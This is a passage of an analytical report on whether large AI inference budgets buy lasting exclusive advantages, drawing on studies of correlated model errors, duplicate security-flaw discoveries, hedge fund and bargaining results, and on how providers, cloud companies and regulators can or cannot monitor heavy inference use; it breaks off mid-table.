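For ten traders and a τ of 3.5, this comes to 0.37, more than the 0.29 they would make if they all knew the exact value. But if all ten make the same error, the total falls to 0.14. The profit from a forecast therefore depends heavily on whether rival firms' models make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Heavy spenders often find the same things as their rivals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Firms that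 rent the best available models may therefore get more similar answers than firms that use weaker ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

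Every question in these tests offers only a few possible answers, but a firm looking for a drug target has to think of the candidates itself.

### Similar ideas

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 leading models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. By their measure, ten hypotheses in materials science amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones when they came from one model, and 3.6 when they came from ten different models. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Rival firms that use models from different companies may therefore not get very different ideas.

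The method may exaggerate the similarity. Bisht and colleagues took it from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argued that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of this uniformity comes from answering the same prompt. Some uniformity remained in a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

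Human researchers' ideas also overlap, so they are a better baseline for comparison. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that ideas from AI agents covered a range only 7.5% narrower than that of human papers in the same research areas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers, and both papers' authors noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. A heavy spender may therefore duplicate the work of rivals who use no AI.

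Longer searches may differ more. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six isolated agents that each tried to improve the same program for training a model. Five found the same first improvement within two experiments, but the agents that got further took separate paths. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that eight runs of one model from the same starting point got stuck for long periods at very different scores. However, more than 20 runs on one machine-learning problem in *ResearchGym* (2026) all produced variations of a single method under different names.

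### Sixteen agents and one open question

The closest thing to a direct test is *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026). Kim gave 16 separate agents the same database of 12,499 porous materials and asked which material would store the most methane. All ran Claude Opus 5, and each could use up to $280 of inference and 1,610 hours of processor time for simulations. The agents did not know about each other.

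The 16 agents searched in very different ways. No two logged the same first five actions in the same order, and the number of materials they reported screening ranged from 106 to 5,006. But 11 of them reported the same copper-based material, which was the best valid one in Kim's own calculations. Those calculations covered 2,344 materials, and each of the top nine had been reported by at least one agent.

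Fifteen of the agents, however, ranked a different material first, and its database entry was wrong. Whoever prepared the entry had removed some of the ions along with the solvent, which left empty space where the simulation could put extra methane. At least ten agents noticed something odd about the material but treated the oddity as the reason for its high score. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never looked at that entry.

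Agents that screened more materials did not report noticeably more of the top ten. The correlation was 0.10 among the 12 agents that said how many they had screened. A firm with a larger budget would have gained little over its rivals here, and if it had invested in its first choice, it would probably have made the same mistake they did.

The experiment makes agreement more likely than it would be in many commercial searches. All the agents used the same model and the same fixed database, in a field where earlier research had already shown roughly how good the best materials are. The budgets were also tiny compared with $10 million.

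### Who else finds a software flaw

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from software security. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, on the private list where people report security flaws in the Linux kernel. Reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most were correct. Every day the list also received duplicate reports of flaws from different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

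TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel's development, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, adds that several researchers often find such a flaw on the same day. But both accounts concern flaws that people chose to report, and many of these may have been cheap to find.

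Controlled tests show more variation. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had ten models each make four identical passes looking for 95 real flaws that AI had previously discovered. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw in at least one of its other passes. Two firms that each make one pass will therefore get different lists. The lists should become more alike as both firms make more passes.

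If two firms search independently, the chance that one has found a particular flaw is the same whether or not the other has found it. If a firm makes a million attempts and finds a flaw that each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding, there is a 63% chance that a rival with a million attempts has found it too, but only a 0.1% chance for a rival with a thousand. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance, the firm is almost certainly the only one to have found the flaw.

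A large budget therefore does much more to keep finds exclusive from small spenders than from other heavy spenders. Among heavy spenders, the finds that stay exclusive are mostly those made by luck.

Real searches tend to miss the same flaws, which makes overlap more likely than if they were independent. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents and found that all eight together caught only one more flaw than the best four. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than independent searches would have. A firm could escape some of this overlap by mixing models, though a rival can do the same. In HoF-Bench, 12 passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with the best single model found 65 for $128.

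A better model may do more than a larger budget to keep rivals from finding the same things. In the code-review test, GPT-6 Sol caught 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model caught. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. But the attempts cost less than $5 each on average, so a rival with one of these models might still have found more of the flaws by trying more times.

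### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

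Two leading laboratories made the same kind of discovery at about the same time. Cryptographers had studied these systems for years, so the weaknesses were presumably hard to find. A laboratory that makes such a discovery can't safely assume that no one else has made it. The companies seem to agree, since they are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 and point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

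But it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. If each found a different one, each had private knowledge until it told somebody. Without the dates, it is also unclear how long the first discoverer was the only one who knew. Even a few weeks could be valuable to a government that used the time to read a rival's messages.

The two searches may not have been fully independent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on two other algorithms, so its readers knew that this kind of search could succeed. The companies also used models that nobody else could rent, and they did not disclose how much inference the discoveries took. The case is therefore better evidence about laboratories with similar unreleased models than about customers with large budgets.

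One coincidence is also not enough to estimate how common coincidences are. If a laboratory or a government had found a weakness alone and kept quiet, that case would not have been counted.

### Measuring the overlap

To settle this, researchers would have to measure how often independent high-budget runs on the same open question find the same things. Kim's experiment, which Kim suggests repeating with a second model, is a good template. The question should have many possible answers that are still unknown but can be confirmed by a test, such as undiscovered flaws in a large program. Several teams would work on it in isolation, some with the same model and others with different ones, at budgets of perhaps $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million per run. Sixteen runs would cost $160,000 at the lowest budget and $16 million at the highest.

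Suppose one team confirms 50 flaws and another confirms 40, with 30 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the flaws the first team found. If the searches were independent, the estimated number of flaws to find would be about 67 (50 × 40 / 30), so a third team could expect to find few new ones. If both teams tended to miss the same flaws, that estimate would be too low.

The researchers would also need to record when each team made each discovery, because a flaw is worth much more to the team that finds it first if a rival takes a year to find it than if the rival finds it the same afternoon. If the overlap rises with the budget and rivals make the same discoveries soon after each other, heavy spenders are in a race much like the one in London. If teams with $1 million keep finding things that other teams with the same budget miss for months, large budgets can buy knowledge that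 stays private, and the trading data are a poor guide to how long the advantage lasts.

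## What heavy spenders have gained so far

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from organizations that have already spent heavily or tested what AI can earn. The main questions in each case are how much they spent, what they gained, who paid for it, and whether the budget explains the gain. A heavy spender may instead have had a better model, better data or good luck.

### A hedge fund with an $18 million Claude bill

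Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a well-known heavy user in finance. Duprey (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the fund spends $18 million a year on Claude to help pick stocks, down from $23 million at the end of October. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, $18 million would buy 450 billion output tokens, 75 times as many as Anthropic's agents wrote to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

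The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to an investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). These figures imply that $100 in the fund in January had become about $539 by the end of June and $189 by the end of September. The loss came in July, when the fund fell 67%. A reader could therefore credit Claude with a fivefold gain or call the $18 million a waste, depending on whether they looked only at the first half of the year or only at the third quarter.

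Neither conclusion would be justified, because the fund was also investing borrowed money. Duprey puts its leverage at up to four times its equity. Ignoring interest, a fund that holds $4 of shares for every $1 of its own gains or loses 80% when the shares rise or fall by 20%, and a 25% fall wipes it out. Lenders demand more collateral well before that (a margin call), and a fund that can't provide it has to sell. Situational Awareness sold most of its public portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

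Leverage can ruin a fund even if its research is right. Duprey notes that revenue had risen 571% at Nebius, an AI cloud company, and profit had risen 632% at the chipmaker SK hynix, but both companies' shares fell between about 27% and 51% in a month. A fund that forecast those results perfectly and bought the shares with four times leverage would have lost everything.

The Claude bill is also tiny compared with the fund, which had over $20 billion in assets at its peak. At that size, Claude had to add only 0.09 percentage points to the yearly return to pay for itself, so it could be an excellent purchase without a detectable effect on the results. If the fund's yearly return varied around its average with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is mild by 2026 standards, it would take about 10,000 years of results to distinguish a one-point improvement from chance at the usual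 confidence level.

It is also hard to say who lost. When a fund buys shares before they rise, it takes part of the gain from the people who sold them. When a fund has to sell in a hurry, the buyer can gain at its expense, as Citadel would have done if the shares recovered. But nobody has to lose when shares rise because companies have become more valuable.

The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting that prices will fall). This should make its future returns easier to interpret, but they will still depend heavily on the price of AI companies in general. About 30% of the portfolio is now in private companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026), and these have no daily market price.

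### Tests of AI as an investor

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) reports a controlled test of AI trading strategies on more than 100 stocks and two decades of past prices. The advantages reported in earlier studies shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. Tests on past prices can also overstate a model's skill, because its training data may include what happened next.

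*LiveTradeBench* (2025) avoided that problem by having 21 models make investment decisions on live prices for 50 days. Models that scored higher in a popular ranking of chatbots did not reliably earn more. But 50 days is a short time to judge an investor, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2025.

Neither study measured the effect of inference budget, since both compared models or strategies. A better test would give one model the same information at two inference budgets and score thousands of forecasts instead of one portfolio. With 5,000 earnings forecasts at each budget, a difference between 52% and 54% correct would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, if the errors were independent. An investment fund with its own archive of forecasts could run this test privately and cheaply, and would have little reason to publish the result.

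### The value of expert labels

In June 2026 Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published evidence that another factor can matter more than inference. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six routine tasks in which analysts sort and interpret documents, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor in US markets. In the firm's example, remarks about Greenland are unlikely to be taken seriously in context, while tariffs on China are highly relevant, although both concern politics and money.

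Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with Bridgewater's investors only about 50% of the time when the instructions just stated the task. Better instructions written by the firm's experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, and automatic methods of improving the instructions added nothing more. The best of these models, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

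Bridgewater then trained an open Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, on human-labelled examples. It first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, and having experts check them all would have been expensive. So the firm trained a model on the non-experts' labels and tested it on the same examples. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the example was difficult or the label was wrong, so the firm sent only those examples to the experts.

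The final model scored 84.7%, making about 15 mistakes per 100 documents, compared with 22 for the best rented model. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task, so a rival renting GPT-5.5 would have paid far more for worse results.

The main advantage here is the experts' judgment, which they could show through examples but not fully put into words. A rival can copy the published training method but not the experts' labels. Cheaper tokens would not help it much, because the rented models fell short by lacking information about what Bridgewater's investors find interesting. Newer models were not catching up quickly either, since GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on these tasks and cost 43% more.

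Bridgewater did not test how much a rented model would improve with a hundred times more inference. More attempts would probably help little if the model made the same mistake each time, but the published results don't settle this. The firm also measured agreement with its own investors rather than profit. If those investors consistently misjudge some documents, the trained model has learned to do the same. Sorting documents is also an early step in investing, far removed from profiting on a trade at someone else's expense.

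### Bargaining with a stronger agent

Gains and losses are easier to see in bargaining, because every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold people's belongings for them. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them.

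The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning the participants exchanged the goods afterwards, but they did not know which one until the end. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

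Comparing the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In two of the markets, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, for $38 through a Haiku agent and $65 through an Opus agent.

If both sides have Opus, these two effects almost cancel out, and the price is 23 cents higher than if both had Haiku. Better agents are therefore like faster computers in high-frequency trading. Each person has a reason to pay for one, but if everybody does, prices end up about where they started.

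Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The extra deals could have been useful trades that would not otherwise have happened, or trades that Opus agents made before Haiku agents could. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, and the three practice markets averaged 199, slightly more than the real one. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so there is no clear sign that replacing Haiku with Opus increased trade overall.

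The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants had seen what they bought and sold in all four markets. Ordinary customers have no such comparison, so someone who sells a bicycle for $38 usually never learns that a better agent would have got $65.

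People who don't know they are losing have no reason to buy a better agent, which helps a strong bargainer keep its advantage. But the study's participants were few and friendly, and the goods were cheap. A company that buys $10 million of steel every month can compare suppliers' quotes, so it would be much more likely to notice that it was losing.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once the researchers allowed for sellers' higher asking prices. That is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), cited by Anthropic, who found that people's instructions and personal characteristics affect how well their agents do. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found, as Project Deal did, that larger models get better terms.

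Project Deal compared two models and did not vary how much inference each agent used. A person with the weaker agent could have caught up without a large budget by switching to Opus, which any paying customer could use. Extra thinking might help less in a short negotiation over a bicycle than in a merger, where an agent could study thousands of pages about the other company.

### The economics of smart contract flaws

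A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves money, usually without a person approving each payment. A thief who finds a flaw in the code may be able to take the money directly, so researchers can compare the cost of searching for flaws with what the flaws are worth. Xiao, Killian and colleagues made this comparison for Anthropic in October 2025, using simulated copies of blockchains so that nobody lost money.

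Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each searched 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws once. Both found the same two flaws, which had a combined value of $3,694. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That left an average profit of $109 per flaw, for a total return of about 6% on the cost of the search. Any real profit would have come entirely from people with money in the contracts, which makes this a nearly pure case of economic rent.

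Stealing from blockchain contracts was also a poor opportunity for someone with a large budget. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain and kept only the 2,849 that were of a common type, had been traded recently, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Searching all of them once cost less than $3,500, so a thief with $10 million could do little with the remaining money except search the same contracts again or look on other blockchains.

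Repeated searches can find more flaws, but Xiao and colleagues saw the benefit of extra runs shrink over the previous year as models became more likely to succeed on the first try. In this case, better models reduced the advantage of a large budget. They also made successful attacks cheaper, as the median number of tokens needed for one fell by about 70% across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of using GPT-5 fell by as much, the profit from the same two flaws would rise from $218 to about $2,650, but every other attacker would have the same lower costs.

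Other people found both flaws at about the same time, as the heavy overlap in reports of Linux flaws would suggest. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by one flaw, an anonymous volunteer rescued it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

The average profit may understate what a persistent attacker could earn, because a few flaws are worth far more than the rest. In a separate test on contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, AI agents took a simulated $4.6 million from 19 contracts, with 92% of it coming from just two. An attacker might therefore lose a little on most searches but more than recover it on one. But Xiao and colleagues chose those contracts because they were known to be vulnerable, so the $4.6 million is revenue before subtracting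 the cost of finding them among thousands of sound contracts.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The program, Project Glasswing, also offered up to $100 million in credits for using AI models. The participants therefore gained both a model that their rivals could not rent and a large inference budget.

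Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to paying customers, was two to three months ahead. These tests mostly measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

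The evidence on finding flaws in the first place is much weaker. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This looks like the effect of a much better model. But Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose sharply at the same moment, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid them to look that hard. (A startup called AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do.)

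Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its developers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. If that is typical, much of the surge elsewhere came from organizations searching their software thoroughly for the first time. However, curl is only one program, and many people had already examined it, so it is hardly representative.

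Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the budget would require running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same unexamined software with the same budget. Without that comparison, the surge in reported flaws shows that spending heavily on a strong model uncovers many flaws, but not whether the model or the spending mattered more.

The other participants' reports are mostly favourable. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the leading models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite human researcher. When a company fixes the flaws these models find in its software, its customers become safer, and the main losers are criminals and spies. The same kind of search that earns a thief $109 at someone else's expense can therefore create value when the software's owner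 pays for it.

### How laboratories use their own models

AI laboratories are among the heaviest users of inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and that one in ten used more than $7,000. The median had reached $2,400 by November, according to a second report summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reads the late-March figure from OpenAI's chart as $14.

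| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use of AI per researcher, at list prices | $14 | $2,400 |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Use rose about 170-fold while the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled. Most of the increase in use probably came from researchers giving agents more work, not from higher spending on each task, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra money bought little. The success rates are also hard to interpret because the models improved between March and October and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. The mix of tasks also changed, according to The Rundown AI.

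A researcher who spends $2,400 a day spends $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. Few universities could pay this much for every researcher.

OpenAI does not pay those prices itself. If it earns the margin of about 70% that SemiAnalysis reports for the industry, producing $2,400 worth of tokens costs it about $720. A customer with the same budget could therefore buy less than a third as much. The advantage is smaller than this when chips are scarce, because OpenAI then gives up $2,400 in sales by using the capacity internally.

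The laboratory also decides how to reassign its chips when one use becomes impossible. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A customer who loses access to a model can also switch to another, but has no say in how the provider divides its chips between customers and its own research.

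The second advantage is time, because laboratories can use a model before outsiders can rent it. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, argues that early access lets their researchers learn to use the model well, while large budgets let them apply what they learn at scale. A rival that gets the model months later still has to learn how to use it.

The laboratories' gains are less certain than their spending. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. This shows that researchers value the agents highly, but the choice was hypothetical and didn't measure output. In interviews, OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights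 for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR came closer to measuring the gain at another laboratory, Anthropic. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. At that rate, a rival still improving at the old pace falls 11 months further behind each year.

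However, METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic was also spending more on other things. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company says its computing power had also grown significantly. A laboratory that doubles its chips, hires more people and gives everyone agents can't easily tell how much each contributed.

Open models' lag behind the laboratories' released models shows no clear trend. It should be growing if internal use were quickly increasing the laboratories' lead, but the estimates exclude unreleased models, so they would miss a lead that exists only in those models. Such a lead would also matter less between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both use agents heavily and each may only be keeping up with the other.

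### What governments have bought

Much less is known about governments. By July 2025 the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, $200 million would buy five trillion output tokens. But the department could spend less than the maximum, and the contracts also covered building and adapting systems, so they do not show how much inference it bought or what it used the inference for.

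Governments can also get access without a large budget. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and the US government learned of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cryptographic discoveries before the public did. A government that hears about a weakness from the company that found it may benefit from an expensive search without paying for it. When Anthropic released a stronger version, Mythos 5, it limited the full model to US institutions that the government had approved. An adversary could not match these advantages in access and information by spending more with the same provider.

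It is not publicly known whether any government has reserved a large block of computing capacity for secret inference. A government could do so through a classified contract or by running an open model in its own data center. It would also measure success differently from a company. A spy agency earns no revenue from reading a rival's messages, so the gain would not appear in any financial accounts.

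This silence is not evidence that governments have gained little, because outsiders would not see a successful program, at least until somebody leaked it or the rival discovered the damage.

### Successful secret users do not publish

The evidence about companies has the same problem. Suppose 100 funds each spend $18 million a year on inference, and ten of them gain a lasting advantage. Those ten have a strong reason to keep quiet, because rivals could copy them, and the other 90 have little to announce. Outsiders mainly hear about a fund when its losses are large enough to make the news, and they might conclude from that one case that heavy spending doesn't work.

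The organizations that publish often have commercial reasons to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and reports that their agents speed up research or find valuable flaws help show customers what those models can do. Thinking Machines Lab, which published Bridgewater's results jointly with the fund, sells the training service that Bridgewater used. Their results may still be correct, but companies are less likely to publicize an expensive project that failed. The published record may therefore omit many of the worst results as well as the best private ones.

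Even a published case can leave out the most valuable part. Bridgewater reported results on data it could make public and said it had seen similar patterns on many other internal tasks, but it did not release its investors' judgments on those tasks or show whether the model had made the fund any money. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence but redacted much of what METR found most informative before the assessment appeared.

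A fairer study would choose the users before anyone knew how they had done. It could compare the profits, patents and security failures, over the next three years, of every customer that spent more than $10 million with a provider in 2026 and of similar companies that spent much less. That would include the heavy spenders that failed and those that succeeded quietly. A researcher would need the providers' billing records, which would not cover any company or government that runs a model on its own machines.

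## Whether outsiders can detect heavy use

A model provider knows how much inference a customer buys and can often work out what it is for, but does not know what the customer earns from the answers. Rivals may notice the earnings but not the spending. Anyone who wants to study heavy spenders has to match their spending to their earnings, and several common arrangements make that harder.

| Outsider | Ordinary case | Zero-retention contract | Spending split among accounts or providers | Open model on private hardware |
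|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Account, volume and often content | Account and volume | Part of the total, unless it can link the accounts | Nothing |
| Cloud company | Chips rented and how hard they run, but usually not the task | No change | Part of the total | Nothing |
| Rivals | Results that reach the market | No change | No change | No change |
| Regulator | Whatever companies give it or the law lets it demand | Less content to demand from the provider | Several partial records | Whatever the owner reports |

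### What providers can see

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all count the tokens in every request and link the counts to a customer's account. Their records separate the tokens a model uses for reasoning from those in its answer. The companies also keep abuse-detection logs, which can include prompts and answers. OpenAI normally keeps these logs for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable. Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model.

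A provider can sometimes link accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI laboratories, which used the answers to train their own models. The exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, roughly 700 per account, so many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic linked them through internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts, and traced some of the accounts to individual researchers.

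The case doesn't show how often a provider fails to make such links, because nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. The laboratories were also collecting training data, which produces huge numbers of similar prompts, a pattern that a fund's research might lack. A firm that openly buys from two providers breaks no rule and gives neither a reason to investigate, but neither can see its total spending.

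Under a zero-retention contract, the provider discards the text but still counts the tokens. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. It is also testing automated checks that look for dangerous patterns across many requests and report only the type and severity of the risk to its staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that lets customers keep the text in their own cloud storage and receive the warnings themselves. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks even when it doesn't keep the text.

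These checks look for things like cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, so an expensive earnings forecast should not trigger them. A regulator who wants to know what a fund asked would have to get the text from the fund, if the fund kept it.

Commercial pressure is reducing what providers can see. Anthropic required 30-day data retention when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, but replaced the rule less than three months later. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to use the models under the old rule. Anthropic designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. It may therefore know least about the customers who would gain most from early financial information.

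### What clouds, rivals and regulators can see

A cloud company that rents out chips can measure how many a customer uses and for how long. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider whether the company could detect dangerous uses, such as a search for software flaws, by watching for unusual amounts of inference. They are uncertain whether such a search would stand out.

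Ordinary use is now so heavy that a firm's undisclosed high-budget use might not stand out. A firm that spends $10 million on inference over 90 days uses about $111,000 worth a day. A software company with 46 engineers would use about as much if each engineer used $2,400 worth a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does. The cloud company may not know how many customers it has, because one actor could be coordinating many accounts that seem separate, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

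Rivals see only products, prices, patents and trades, and they may not realize that they are losing, as Anthropic's bargaining experiment showed. Regulators depend on what others tell them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari found no similar threshold for inference. The laboratories' own use is especially hard to see. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that US policymakers cannot track what AI inside private companies can do and should require those companies to report more.

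### The record an investigator would need

Aquilina and colleagues could identify the losers of London's trading races only because the exchange had kept records of failed attempts and the researchers could request them under Section 165 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act. As far as they know, theirs was the first study to use such data.

For inference, the equivalent record would be the providers' logs of how many tokens each customer used, on which model and when. Ansari rates this kind of accounting as ready for use because all four companies already do it. The logs would show whether a few customers buy most of the inference and whether several funds raise their spending in the same week. They would also include the firms that spent heavily and found nothing.

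But the logs would not show what the tokens were used for or how much profit they produced. Two funds that each used 100 billion tokens in October may have been forecasting the same company's earnings or working on different things. The London messages, by contrast, included a share and a price, so researchers could see what each firm was trying to trade and calculate what winning was worth.

A financial regulator could fill part of this gap by matching the logs with trading records. If a fund's token use jumped in the week before it bought 20 million shares, the regulator would know which prompts to ask for. It would have to ask quickly. The London data covered nine weeks, and by the end of a period that long, a provider that deletes text after 30 days would already have deleted more than half of the text from it.

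The regulator would also have to trust the logs. *DiFR* (2025) offers a partial check, designed to confirm that a provider ran the model it claims. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model with the same prompt and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), then compares the copy's predictions with the provider's answer. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding, so the method checks whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

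Within 300 output tokens, the method could detect that a provider had used a cheaper, compressed version of a model, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a compressed run would look more suspicious than an honest one in more than 999 of 1,000 comparisons. But the check needs the prompt and the answer, which a zero-retention provider no longer has. It can test an entry in the log but can't detect that one is missing.

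Logs are least useful against governments. Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, though a second person also rated seven of the methods. That person gave five the same score and two a more pessimistic one.

### Recognizing work from the hardware

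If a firm or government runs an open model on its own chips, outsiders may have only physical evidence, such as the chips' electricity use. Several research groups have tried to recognize AI training from such evidence, because proposed international agreements would limit training. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October 2026) simulated a meter that measures the power of an entire data center.

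| Study | Data | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
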